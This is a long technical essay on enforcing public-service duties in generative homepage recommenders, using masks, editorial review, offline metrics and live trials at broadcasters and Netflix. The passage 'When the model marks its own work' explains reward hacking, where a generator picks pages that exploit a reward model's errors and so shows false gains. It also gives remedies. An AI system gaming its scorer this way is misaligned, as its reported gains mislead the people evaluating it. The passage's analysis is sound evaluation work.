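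A page can't meet a duty if the candidate lists inherited from an older system contain too few of the programmes that duty covers. For example, if the lists contain only one regional programme for a viewer, no mask can put two on that viewer's page. This shortage is most likely when the older system picks candidates by predicted engagement. A broadcaster that keeps such lists should add enough of the programmes its duties cover, even if the old system would not have selected them.

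### What a forced choice costs

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on language models, guarantees what a decoder can produce, "not what the model prefers". The same limit applies to recommenders. Suppose a regional minimum has become due and the model gives 200 regional programmes a combined probability of 2%, an average of 0.01% each. The mask multiplies each probability by 50 but adds no information about which programme the viewer would like. If the top programme has 0.04% and the next 0.03%, their order may be little more than noise. The page would then satisfy the rule with a programme the viewer may well skip.

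Even when the total is low, the model's choice can still be better than random. Su and colleagues trained models on Amazon reviews after removing every purchase history that included one of the newest 2% of products, then tested whether the models could predict purchases of those products. For beauty products, a model that could choose any product never ranked the right new one first. With a mask that permitted only new products, it did so 4.29% of the time, compared with 0.42% for random guessing. The model had learned something useful from similar older products.

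Their live test at YouTube was more encouraging. They restricted a generator to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days, out of a total of 100 million to 1 billion. Every video it produced met the rule. Views of these fresh videos rose by 5.1%, and the click-through rate on recommendations rose by 0.15%. But this generator was only an extra source of candidates for a feed of short videos, so it did not decide what people saw. It also had 20 million videos to choose from, whereas a broadcaster's regional quota might leave a few dozen programmes.

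Masks that only block codes belonging to no real item seem to do little harm. *ZeroGR* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared applying such a mask before and after the model computes probabilities. On a public set of film ratings, the two methods returned 99.9% of the same items. One reason is that a trained model already gives nearly all its early probability to codes that can lead to real items. A public-interest rule is different because it matters most when the model would have chosen something else. The broadcaster can track how strongly each mask overrides the model by recording how much probability it removes. The scores in GenPage's live version are not probabilities, so the equivalent warning sign there is a wide gap between the scores of the best blocked programme and the best permitted one.

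A mask can also take effect too late. Suppose the model is choosing between a Crime row and a Nature row, and the next programme must be regional. It gives Crime a probability of 60% and Nature 40%. Without the mask, it would then choose a regional programme 5% of the time in a Crime row and 50% of the time in a Nature row. Both rows contain some regional programmes, so the mask permits both, and the model will probably choose Crime. It then has to fill the next place with a regional crime series that it rates poorly.

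A model that took the coming rule into account would weight each row by its chance of leading to a permitted programme:

Crime: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

Nature: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

Nature would then get 0.20/0.23, or 87%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that exact results require weighting each token by the probability that the output will finish within the rules. Ordinary masks skip this calculation because it would require estimating every possible continuation.

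Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, prove that this error can occur even if the model knows perfectly how relevant everything is. In their analysis of document search, for large vocabularies, the error is at least about

0.05 · A / p

where p is the share of documents that the rule permits and A measures how concentrated relevance is in a few documents. For the same A, halving the permitted share doubles this minimum error. The proof assumes that the permitted documents are a random selection, and it concerns codes of several tokens, so it applies to rows and programmes only by analogy. But it does suggest that narrow quotas cause more trouble than broad ones.

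One partial remedy is to look one step ahead. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) does this for generated text in under half a millisecond. Another is to apply the masks during training as well as on the live service, as ByteDance does. A model trained under a regional quota can learn that a Crime row tends to give poor results when a regional programme is due. This method suits page-level training better than training on old pages, because the rows on those pages did not have to meet the quota.

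### Masks, rewards and re-ranking

A broadcaster can enforce the same duty with a mask, encourage it with a reward, or generate the page first and then rearrange it.

| | Mask | Reward | Re-ranking a finished page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Strict, if the labels are right and a valid page exists | None for any single page | Strict, if the page or a reserve list has enough suitable items |
| Relevance | Later items can adapt to the required one, but it may be a poor choice | The model can learn where the required item fits best | The rest of the page stays as the model composed it without the required item |
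| Speed | Extra work at each token | No extra work when the page loads | One extra step at the end |
| Explaining it to a regulator | One sentence, plus a record of what the mask blocked | A weight and figures from past pages | One sentence, plus the page before and after |

ByteDance compared rewards with masks directly, using single lists without rows. When it handled its rules through a reward, 3.08% of checks on the mix of content types and 2.01% of checks on the spread of categories failed. When it used masks to restrict generation instead, the failure rates fell to 0.11% and 0.30%. Some failures remained because some rules were only preferences and some requests had no valid list. The reward model rated the restricted lists slightly lower for clicks and sales, but the differences were smaller than the day-to-day variation.

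Re-ranking worked well at LinkedIn, where a live test nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no statistically significant change in the business measures. However, re-ranking a generated page would disrupt its composition, a problem LinkedIn did not face because its model had scored each person separately. Filtering after generation can also leave too little to show, because the filter may remove everything the model generated.

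Re-ranking is the most transparent method for a regulator, because comparing the page before and after re-ranking shows exactly what the rule changed. A mask can be nearly as transparent if the service records the model's preferred token whenever the mask blocks it. A reward is the hardest to explain, because the broadcaster can state the weight it gave to regional programmes but cannot identify the part of the network that put one on a particular page.

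As a middle course between a mask and a reward, a service can lower a token's score without blocking it, or raise the score of items it wants to promote. ByteDance does this with adverts. Every increase it tested raised the value to advertisers and reduced the share of users who bought something. A broadcaster that boosted regional programmes could adjust the strength from day to day without retraining, but it would lose the guarantee that a mask gives and would probably face a similar trade-off.

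The methods also work together. Masks suit a few rules that must always hold, such as a pinned news row, and training can make the masks intervene less often. ByteDance's deployed system combines training with adjustments during generation. Its lists had almost the same variety of categories as the older system's when the adjustments were off, and about 7% more when they were on.

In a week-long live test, this system replaced separate stages for re-ranking and for mixing content types, while the business rules stayed the same for both groups of users. Sales value per user rose by 2.63%, and assembling the lists took 13% less time. The test does not show how much of the effect came from the masks and how much from the new model, but it does show that a large service can move its rules from the end of the pipeline into generation and still improve its results.

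## Checking pages before release

Masks enforce only the rules someone has thought to write, so a page can obey them all and still be one that no editor would publish. For instance, a row called "Feel-good favourites" might open with a film about a suicide. The BBC has described in unusual detail how it checks for such problems before releasing a recommender. Its editors judged individual recommendations, so the procedure needs some adapting for whole generated pages.

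### The BBC's procedure

Three groups share the work: data scientists, product managers, who set a recommender's objectives, and editors, who know the BBC's guidelines. As of 2023, they went through these steps:

1. **Kick-off.** All three groups meet at the start and keep meeting while the data scientists explore possible approaches.
2. **Decision logs.** Editors and data scientists record editorial issues, the rules that deal with them and how the software implements those rules.
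3. **Choice of model.** Data scientists compare algorithms on past data. Editors and product managers from the service concerned decide which trade-offs they can accept, such as higher accuracy with lower coverage.
4. **Content audit.** Editors check how much content there is, how broad it is and how well its labels describe it.
5. **Stress list.** Editors pick items that are likely to cause trouble, such as those on political, legal or distressing subjects.
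6. **Scoring.** A prototype makes recommendations from sample content. Editors rate them in an internal web tool, which has a purpose-built scale and a box for comments.
7. **Adjustment.** Data scientists change the algorithm or add rules, and editors score the new results. They repeat this until the scores reach a threshold.
8. **Monitoring.** Staff watch the recommender's live output before the public can see it. The BBC releases it only if quality stays above a threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

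The stress list is probably the most useful part to copy, because a recommender can behave well on thousands of ordinary programmes and fail on a few difficult ones that a random sample would mostly miss. In *Building editorial values into scalable algorithmic recommendation systems*, a BBC talk, Alvarez calls the scoring a "subjective evaluation framework". The BBC had no established metrics for its values, so it asked whether editors would accept the results. It did not publish the threshold or the number of weeks, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the test was.

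Once a recommender was live, the BBC still judged its success by click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that people click. The BBC called this part of its approach naive and said that replacing it would take a long time. If two versions pass the editors' test, the one that only narrowly passed will look better if it gets more clicks. After several years of such choices, the editors' minimum may become the normal standard.

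### What has changed since

When Iordache and colleagues interviewed BBC staff in 2024, the chief product officer put growth in use first and breadth second. The editorial lead for recommenders said that an editor must oversee anything that creates an editorial experience, but some product staff saw editors' involvement as "something that slows us down". The BBC had also reorganised its teams so that several products could share one piece of recommender software. Sharing saves work, but each product still needs its own stress list, since a war report that suits the news app may be wrong for a sports page.

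The larger change is that software now controls more of the page. In 2024, editors decided the order of the rows on iPlayer, the BBC's video service, and curated much of its homepage by hand. By December 2025, *What does "Recommendation" mean?* (BBC, 2025) listed the selection and order of iPlayer's rows among the BBC's recommendations. Another help page (BBC, 2025) described most rows as tailored to the viewer, either by choosing relevant collections or by re-ordering editors' suggestions. Neither page describes a generative model, but having editors rate one recommendation at a time now covers less of what an iPlayer viewer experiences.

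There is little sign of a replacement for click-through. The BBC's *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (October 2025) still listed metrics for public service optimisation as a research gap. The BBC describes testing its search models on historical data before launch for relevance, diversity of results, and fairness across topics and communities, followed by human review. A good test for search results may not suit a homepage, though, because a homepage doesn't respond to a request.

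### Whose pages should editors read?

In December 2023, BBC data scientists showed iPlayer's editors what the service might recommend to people based on their listening on BBC Sounds. The test data, which the team nicknamed the Halloween dataset, combined listening records from October with the programmes available on 31 October, so the mock pages were full of programmes about ghosts and vampires.

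The data scientists liked to reuse one fixed set of records to compare each experiment with the last, but one such set was nearly two years old, and editors find it hard to judge recommendations from a catalogue that no longer exists. The mock pages also showed individual users without sorting them by age or any other group, so editors who worried about how the BBC served minorities had to guess from the users they happened to see.

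Choosing which users' pages to check matters more with a page generator, because each review covers a whole page made for a particular person. A broadcaster can take real profiles from its records, remove the names, and show editors each viewer's recent history beside the generated page.

A simple random draw is weaker than it looks. If a fault affects a share p of pages, the chance that n random pages contain no example of it is

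(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of pages have a fault, a random sample of 300 pages has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Editors could therefore read 300 clean pages and still be unable to rule out a fault on 10,000 of every million. A group that makes up 1% of the audience would supply only about three of the 300 pages. The broadcaster should instead sample a fixed number of pages from each group it has a duty to serve, and weight the results by group size to get an overall figure. Even 50 clean pages per group would rule out only faults that affect more than about 6% of that group's pages.

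Synthetic profiles help engineers test rare cases. An engineer can write the history of a viewer who joined today, or one who has watched four programmes about eating disorders in a week, and see what the model generates. Synthetic profiles also allow exact comparisons. If two profiles have the same history and differ only in whether the language setting is English or Welsh, any difference between the pages comes from that setting. But an invented history may resemble nothing in the training data, which makes the model's response to it a poor guide to what real viewers would get. Copying a real history and changing one detail is usually more reliable.

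Each test also needs a script for scrolling and other viewer actions. GenPage often adds rows in response to what the viewer has just done, so a test that stops at the first screen misses most of the page. One script could scroll past every row, and another could open a documentary's details page and go back.

The BBC's monitoring step relies on a recommender staying much the same for weeks, but Netflix updates GenPage daily. A broadcaster could have editors approve each major version and then run every daily update on the same few thousand profiles. Software would compare the new pages with the previous day's and send those that changed most to an editor. If an update failed, the service would keep the old version for another day.

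### Tests for every page

Software can check far more pages than editors can. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) recommends "correctness testing", which checks whether a recommender meets specific functional requirements, separately from its average accuracy. The builders of POPROX, the news research platform, found such tests rare in published work. On a generated page, they would look for duplicates, missing news rows, programmes unsuitable for a child's profile and shortfalls in regional content.

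A mask should already prevent many of these faults, but masks have bugs, so whoever writes the test should work from the duty itself and not reuse the mask's code. Even then, a murder series mislabelled as education will pass both the mask and the test if they rely on the same label. This is one reason to keep the BBC's content audit.

Higley and colleagues also want offline tests to include the whole system, with its filters, re-rankers and business logic. They found that published methods for bias, fairness and diversity often conflict, because they intervene in the same component or pursue opposing goals. A method that works alone can therefore fail when combined with another. For GenPage, tests should cover the finished page, including the ranked ends of long rows and any promotion that other software inserts.

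Rating items one at a time cannot catch faults that arise when harmless items appear together. For example, a drama about a kidnapping is fine on its own but not beside live coverage of a missing child.

Nobody can review every combination, since a catalogue of 20,000 programmes has nearly 200 million pairs. Editors can instead tag programmes by sensitive subject and mark which subjects should never appear next to each other. With 40 subjects, they would have 780 pairs of different subjects to review. On a page with three rows of five, software then has to check only 22 pairs of neighbouring places, 12 side by side and 10 one above the other. It can check row titles against items in the same way, which would catch the film about suicide under "Feel-good favourites".

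A programme can also be wrong for a particular viewer. The BBC lowers the weight of programmes about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders so that they appear only when they are very relevant. This is sensible for a page about mental health, but if a model infers relevance from someone's viewing, the rule may show these programmes mainly to people who already watch a lot of them, some of whom may be unwell. The easiest way to check for this is to generate pages for synthetic profiles.

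A check that uses only subject tags will miss a page whose farming programmes all take the farmers' side. Catching it would require tags that also record viewpoints, or an editor to read the page.

An average score hides the few bad pages, which matter most. If 98 pages score 5 out of 5 and two score 1, the average is 4.92. A release threshold should therefore require both a minimum average and no pages with serious faults. Higley and colleagues make a similar case for "distributional evaluation", which means checking which users and items a system serves badly. They had noticed that their own system favoured some topics, possibly because the training data favoured them too.

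### Can a language model read the pages?

Editors' time limits how many pages they can check, since reading 600 pages at three minutes each takes 30 hours. The European Broadcasting Union has tested whether language models could rate content for public service values. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) compared several models with a panel of experienced editors from European public broadcasters. The models and editors rated news articles for diversity, depth of analysis, attention to the future and relevance across borders. Mel and Noir report promising agreement between them, but the ratings covered single articles, not whole pages.

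Language models can also judge how relevant recommendations are. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) ranked several recommenders using a model's labels and compared that ranking with one based on human labels. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87, which means that, if there were no ties, they put about 93% of pairs of recommenders in the same order. Giving the model more of a person's history improved its labels. In podcast recommendation, the method was useful for choosing which systems to send to human reviewers and then to live tests.

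A language model seems best used on a homepage as a first screen. It could read every test page and pass the doubtful ones to editors, who would also read some of the pages it approved to find out what it misses. High agreement on which recommender is better doesn't show that the model will spot the one page in 5,000 with a dangerous combination of items.

Editors' opinions can also replace clicks as the standard for comparing systems. *Incorporating Editorial Feedback in the Evaluation of News Recommender Systems* (2024) takes this approach at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, on the grounds that user feedback alone may not capture what matters in news.

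### Why offline scores mislead

Engineers usually test a recommender offline, on records of what people did. They hide some of what each person watched and check whether the new model would have recommended it. Suppose the old service offered a viewer ten comedies and they watched two. A new model that recommends the same ten scores two hits. One that swaps a watched comedy for a documentary loses a hit, even if the viewer would have loved the documentary, because the records contain no reaction to something the service never offered. These tests therefore favour models that imitate the old service, which is a serious handicap for any public-interest duty that requires the service to change what it recommends.

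Checks before release can also mispredict which model will get the most engagement. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model with the best predicted accuracy at ARD did not win the live test.

Pages with several rows are also hard to score, because standard measures assume one ranked list. A common measure gives a hit at rank k a score of 1/log₂(k + 1). On a page with rows of five, the first programme in the second row is sixth if we count along the rows, so a hit there scores 0.36. If we count down the columns, it is second and scores 0.63.

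POPROX's builders wanted to divide their newsletter into sections, such as top news and personalised stories, but a sectioned newsletter would be hard to evaluate with the tools their researchers knew, so they kept the single list. They continued to rely largely on "taste-testing", which means looking at the recommendations and deciding whether they seem right, though they did not find this entirely satisfactory.

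On engagement, the results of Netflix's offline tests matched those of its live test. The version of GenPage that went live had beaten the existing rankers at predicting which titles viewers would respond to well. But the offline scores measured single rows and titles, so they did not show the unplanned shifts in the mix between, for example, films and series. Counting the categories on a large sample of generated pages takes little effort and might have revealed the shifts before any viewer saw them.

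### When the model marks its own work

Offline evaluation is weakest for the version of GenPage that learns from whole pages, because the same reward model is used to train it and to score its pages. Wang and colleagues treat the rising scores as little more than confirmation that training worked.

An artificial example shows how misleading such scores can be. If 1,000 pages are all worth exactly 10 units to a viewer, and a reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the page with the highest predicted reward will score about 13.2 on average. Choosing it looks like a gain of 32%, but the viewer gains nothing. This is a simple form of reward hacking, and checking the page with the same score won't reveal it, because the page was chosen for the error in that score.

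Wang and colleagues name three possible remedies: held-out reward models, rule-based evaluation and counterfactual estimators.

A held-out reward model, which training never uses, will score the chosen page at about 10 and expose the false gain if its errors are unrelated to those of the first model. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will score the page at about 12.6, and most of the false gain will remain. To make the errors less alike, the team can start the held-out model from a different pretrained network, since Netflix starts both its generator and its reward model from the same one. Training it on different pages would help more, ideally including some that the service arranged at random. The team also has to use it sparingly, because engineers who try 50 versions of the generator and keep the one it scores highest are optimising against it too.

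Rule-based tests need labels and a written rule, but no prediction. If the rule requires a news row, software can check whether the page has one. The result is valid even if the rule was also part of the training reward, because the page still complies. But compliance doesn't show that the page serves the rule's purpose, so a broadcaster that rewards documentaries in training should keep a related test out of training, such as how many different subjects those documentaries cover. Rule-based tests also don't measure whether anyone will enjoy the page.

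Counterfactual estimators use real responses to old pages to estimate how a new generator would have performed. The basic version counts each old page more heavily if the new generator is likelier to produce it:

estimated reward = average of [ observed reward × P(page | new generator) / P(page | old service) ]

Suppose that in 1,000 visits, the old service put a documentary row second on a random 10% and fourth on the rest. The average reward was 9.4 when the row was second and 10 when it was fourth. The new generator would put it second half the time, so the 100 visits with the row second each get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and the other 900 each get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is 9.7, which is the correct estimate for the new generator, obtained without showing its pages to any viewer. But because a few visits carry so much weight, the estimate is only about as precise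 as one from 360 equally weighted visits.

The weights can become very large for whole pages. If the new generator were 1.5 times as likely as the old service to make each choice on an eight-token page, the page's weight would be 1.5⁸, or about 26. With 50 tokens it would be over 600 million, and that one visit would outweigh all the others. Wang and colleagues cite the high variance of such corrections as a reason for training against a reward model. Engineers can cap the weights, which introduces some bias, or use the old responses only to correct a reward model's predictions. They can also test just one decision, such as the position of the documentary row, and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

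Reweighting can't show how comedy fans would respond to a documentary row in second place if the old service never put one there for them. The live version of GenPage always takes the highest-scoring token, so its records contain no random variation unless engineers add some. A broadcaster that wants to use this method has to start varying its existing pages at random, and recording the probabilities, well before the new generator is ready to test.

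## Measuring the effect in live trials

An A/B test gives a random group of users a new version of a service and compares them with users who keep the old version over the same days, so it can measure how people respond to pages the old service never made. No public broadcaster seems to have published an A/B test of a model that generates whole pages. The live evidence comes from Netflix's test of GenPage and from trials of single lists and rows, several of them at European media companies.

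### Five lists at ARD

In spring 2025, ARD tested five ways of filling one list of recommendations in ARD Mediathek, its video service. The trial lasted two weeks and covered 109,318 registered users, who received about 1.4 million recommendations. Hauck and colleagues assigned 30% of the users to each of three personalised methods:

- **Nearest neighbours** recommends programmes that tend to share an audience with the ones a person has watched.
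- **Matrix factorisation** learns a short list of numbers for each person and each programme, and recommends the programmes that match best.
- **A neural network** learns to fill the gaps in an incomplete viewing history.

Another 5% of users saw a random selection of highlights chosen by editors, and the last 5% saw random programmes from the available pool. For every group, ARD removed programmes the user had already watched and news more than 48 hours old, and recommended only the first episode of a series.

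| Method | Click-through rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

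The playback rate is the average share of a programme that people play once they start it. Nearest neighbours, the simplest personalised method, clearly had the highest rate, though by a modest margin. Its lead in click-through rate over the other two could be due to chance. It also took 14 minutes to train, while the neural network, which offline tests had favoured, took almost four hours.

Nearest neighbours also had the best coverage and the lowest popularity bias of the three, so on these measures ARD did not have to choose between engagement and public value. But the nearest-neighbour list was the least diverse of all five. The differences between the personalised methods are small, and the diversity measure usually varies little, so I would not draw strong conclusions from the ranking.

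Hauck and colleagues define their diversity measure as the average cosine similarity between programme descriptions. By that definition, a higher number would mean a less varied list, yet they treat higher numbers as more diverse. Their reading is probably right, because random lists, which should be the most varied, have the highest number. A broadcaster that wants to copy the measure should still check the formula first.

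The trial provides little evidence of how well editors do. Their list stayed the same for two weeks while ARD retrained the models every other day, and users saw random parts of the list rather than an order an editor had chosen. The list's 3.6% coverage mostly reflects its length.

The popularity bias of 79.4% is partly due to the pool ARD recommends from, which already consists largely of popular programmes. Even random selection scored 44.5%. To get far below 44.5%, ARD would have to widen the pool as well as change the algorithm.

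Playback rate is a risky criterion for a service with an educational remit. Watching 45 minutes of a 90-minute documentary scores 50%, while finishing a five-minute clip scores 100%. A broadcaster that chose its page generator by playback rate could unintentionally favour short programmes.

### Personalising a fifth of the score

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Aftenposten, a privately owned Norwegian newspaper. Its mobile front page is one long feed. Editors place the first four articles and three or four others further down. Software fills the remaining places from a pool the editors choose.

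Before the trial, every reader got the same automatic ranking, based 50% on popularity, 25% on recency and 25% on recent click-through rate. The new version reduced these weights to 40%, 20% and 20%, and gave the remaining 20% to each reader's predicted interest. About 58,000 subscribers took part for 34 days from the end of November 2023.

Click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%. Nearly all of this came from less scrolling. Readers clicked 1.2% more articles each, but 11.7% fewer articles appeared on their screens. They were no more likely than before to abandon an article just after opening it, so the extra clicks don't look like the result of clickbait.

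On an average day, the personalised group saw 245 different articles between them, while the control group saw 142. Impressions (appearances on a screen) were also spread more evenly across the newspaper's sections. The Gini index, which is 0 when every section gets an equal share, fell from 0.650 to 0.615. The most popular fifth of articles received 84.0% of a reader's clicks on average, down from 87.6%.

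Holzleitner and colleagues also report that the daily popularity of recommended articles fell by 49%. They calculate popularity by dividing impressions by the number of different articles shown, so the fall combines the wider selection with the reduced scrolling and is not a separate effect.

All the figures on sections pool readers together. If each reader had narrowed to one favourite section, and the favourites differed, the pooled distribution could still have become more even. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a similar pattern at Spotify. More personalised recommendations raised podcasts streamed per user by 28.9% compared with popularity-based ones, but each person's listening became less varied and listeners had less in common. A broadcaster with a duty to offer everyone variety therefore has to calculate diversity for each person before averaging.

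Less scrolling is convenient for readers but can hurt anything placed low on the page. If total impressions fall by 11.7%, a category that had 10% of them needs an 11.3% share to be seen as often as before. Aftenposten's editors place some articles lower in the feed to fulfil the paper's mission, and those could have lost readers. The analysis left out all editor-placed articles, so it can't show whether they did. It also covered only established subscribers on mobile devices, and did not measure whether personalisation kept people subscribed.

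### Swapping popular films for less popular ones

The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tried to reduce popularity bias in a row of films on its streaming service. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*. Half the users saw a row re-ranked to match how much each user's past viewing favoured popular films.

The standard settings from earlier research failed in the first few days. The method re-ranked ten films, but it mostly replaced those at the end of the row, and too few people scrolled that far. The team therefore re-ranked only the first five. The team had also defined "popular" as the top 20% of films, which classed nearly everyone as a fan of popular films and left more than 70% of the test group with an unchanged row, so it cut the threshold to 5%.

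The main trial then ran in three phases of about a month each:

| Change to the film row | Click-through rate, ordinary row | Click-through rate, changed row | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of films count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% |
| Less popular films added at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

The results of the first two phases are borderline, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.05 on a one-sided test. The third is somewhat firmer, at 0.02, but that version ignored whether the added films suited the viewer, so its result is hard to credit to the careful re-ranking. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people may have been curious about films they had not seen before. That curiosity may wear off, so the higher clicks seen over a month may not last a year.

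The changed row reduced popularity bias without widening coverage. In the first phase, its users saw 2,682 different films in the row, compared with 3,038 in the control group, but they watched 2,884 different films, compared with 2,545. Since they watched more films than the row showed them, the viewing figures must include films they found elsewhere. Whether a broadcaster counted this phase as a success would therefore have depended on whether its target was for coverage or for the number of different films watched, since only the second figure rose.

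### Bandits

ZDF has tested recommenders that use multi-armed bandits, algorithms that repeatedly choose among options, learn from the responses and sometimes pick one with little data. Suppose a documentary has had two clicks in 20 showings and a crime series 150 in 1,000. The observed rates are 10% and 15%, but the documentary's true rate could easily be 20%. A bandit that accounts for this uncertainty will keep showing the documentary occasionally until it has better evidence. GenPage's training does roughly the opposite when it marks down programmes with few showings.

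According to Grün, ZDF used a bandit to automate the row "Newly available", which editors of its channel ZDFinfo had previously filled by hand. An A/B test compared the bandit with the editorial version on clicks, coverage and topic diversity. ZDF also used a bandit for part of the "stage", the large promotional area at the top of the page, with the viewer's audience segment as an input. The automated slots showed 150 different items a day. Clicks depended strongly on a slot's position, so a bandit that learns from clicks needs to correct for position.

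Grün concluded that "exploration is key". He reported that forcing in varied or random programmes improved ZDF's business measures, and that automatic recommendations led people to watch a far wider range of items and more niche content. These early results, presented in 2023, concern separate parts of a page that editors had laid out. A bandit also cannot make up for a thin catalogue, and Grün pointed out that the service first needs diverse programmes and labels that let software recognise them.

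NRK and VRT have also worked on bandits. Degryse (2025) presented VRT's work in *Multi-armed bandits for recommender optimization* at a European Broadcasting Union event with NRK and ZDF. Kiltz (2025) spoke for ZDF at the same event in *Contextual multi-armed bandits*. Published trials that report public value in as much detail as ARD's are still hard to find from these broadcasters, SVT, NPO or the BBC.

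*Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a bandit system that the Swiss broadcaster RTS uses to suggest five films for a slot in the television schedule. It scores each film for audience potential, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and the state of the broadcasting rights. The weights on these scores depend on the slot, so novelty can count for more late on a weekday than on a holiday evening.

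The system learns the weights from the choices of RTS's schedulers, who can also mark which aims mattered for a decision. Maëtz and colleagues judged it mainly by how well it reproduced those choices in past schedules. This shows whether software can learn editors' priorities, but not how the audience would respond or whether those priorities satisfy the remit.

The closest precedent for a homepage is again at Spotify. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the mix of content types, such as music and podcasts, to the listener's circumstances. Spotify has deployed it, with higher engagement and more listening to less mainstream content types. However, the system learns which mix people respond to, and a public broadcaster may be obliged to offer one that gets less response.

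Trials on news platforms provide some further evidence that a rule about content need not reduce engagement. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) made article lists more varied on a large news platform for two weeks, using a language model to judge how similar the articles were. Both diversity and click-through rate rose, and readers in a follow-up study found the recommendations more relevant. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a trial on Japan's most popular news app that restricted recommendations to high-quality articles, identified using expert judgment and rules of thumb. The restriction raised clicks and advertising sales.

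### GenPage's live test

Only GenPage reports a live trial of a page that one model generates row by row. Wang and colleagues compared five versions with Netflix's existing homepage for 14 days. The best version raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%), and the service responded 20% faster. Though small, the engagement gain was among Netflix's largest from an algorithm in recent years.

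Picking the best of five versions tends to exaggerate the gain a little, since the winner is often partly lucky. That matters less here because all five did comparably well. Netflix uses the test's metric to decide what to launch, so it measures commercial success. The test did not include the version trained by reinforcement learning.

This test also produced the unplanned shifts in the mix of titles, for example between series and films. The old and new systems chose from the same lists of eligible rows and titles, so the shifts presumably came from how GenPage chose among them.

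Wang and colleagues suspect that GenPage personalises more precisely than the old system, and that this exposed flaws in parts kept from the old system, such as the reward. People found something to engage with after seeing fewer items, as at Aftenposten. Netflix plans to investigate those parts and adjust them where appropriate to get the mix it wants.

The shifts are a product question for Netflix, but they could put a broadcaster in breach of its duties. Suppose documentaries receive 10% of the attention on the old page and 8% on the new one, while engagement rises by 0.24%. A team that launches whatever raises engagement would choose the new page and cut documentaries' share of attention by a fifth.

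More precise personalisation can also reduce some viewers' exposure to a genre without changing the average. Suppose documentaries' share of attention rises from 15% to 18% among the half of viewers who like them and falls from 5% to 2% among the other half. The average is still 10%, but the second group has lost more than half of its exposure to documentaries.

Correcting the mix may also reduce the 0.24% gain, which comes from pages that include the shifts and may partly depend on them. A broadcaster that restored its documentaries to 10% would therefore have to run the test again.

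### Writing the duties into the test

Before the trial starts, a broadcaster should set a minimum for each duty and the largest loss of engagement it will accept. Otherwise, a team that sees viewing time rise will find it easy to decide that a small fall in regional programmes doesn't matter. The board can approve these numbers as it does the minimums used in training.

The decision should depend on the confidence intervals as well as the estimates. If the broadcaster will accept a 1% loss of viewing time, the whole interval has to lie above −1%. An estimate of −0.3% passes if its interval runs from −0.8% to 0.2%, but fails if the interval runs from −2.6% to 2.0%, even though one could truthfully report that the trial found "no significant loss".

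Here is how the results of an invented trial might look:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result, with 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per person | Loses no more than 1% | −0.3% (−0.8% to 0.2%) | Yes |
| Attention to public-interest programmes, all users | At least 25% | 26.1% (25.8% to 26.4%) | Yes |
| People below their own monthly minimum | No more than 5% | 7.2% (6.9% to 7.5%) | No |
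| Catalogue recommended to at least 100 people | At least 40% | 46% | Yes |

This version should not launch, because too many people got too little public-interest content even though the average was fine. The last row requires 100 people per programme because the usual definition of coverage is too easy to meet in a large trial. Coverage depends on how many people are in the group, so resampling users does not give a simple margin for it, and the row has no interval. For the same reason, the broadcaster should compare groups of equal size.

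Requiring a version to pass the test for every duty protects each duty, but makes a compliant version more likely to fail by chance. With five duties and independent tests, a compliant version that has a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Running a larger trial or designing the version to exceed its minimums comfortably improves those odds.

A trial needs at least three groups to measure how much the duties reduce engagement. One keeps the old page, one gets a generator trained only for engagement, and one gets the generator with the duties built in. If their engagement scores are 100, 100.4 and 99.9, the duties reduce engagement by about 0.5 points, but replacing the old page with the compliant generator reduces it by only 0.1. A board that saw only the comparison with the old page would underestimate the effect of the duties, while a board that saw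 only the comparison between the two generators might wrongly conclude that launching the compliant one would noticeably reduce viewing.

The engagement-only group raises an ethical problem for a public broadcaster because users in that group get pages that may not fulfil the remit. Keeping the group small, and applying the strictest rules as masks in every group, would limit the harm.

The broadcaster also has to measure the whole page. Holzleitner and colleagues recount a 2010 trial at Google News in which clicks on the recommended items rose by 30%, while the overall click-through rate on the homepage stayed the same. The recommendations had taken clicks from other parts of the page. A new documentary row could likewise take plays from documentaries in other rows. If the new row gets 1,000 plays while the others lose 800, documentaries gain only 200 plays overall.

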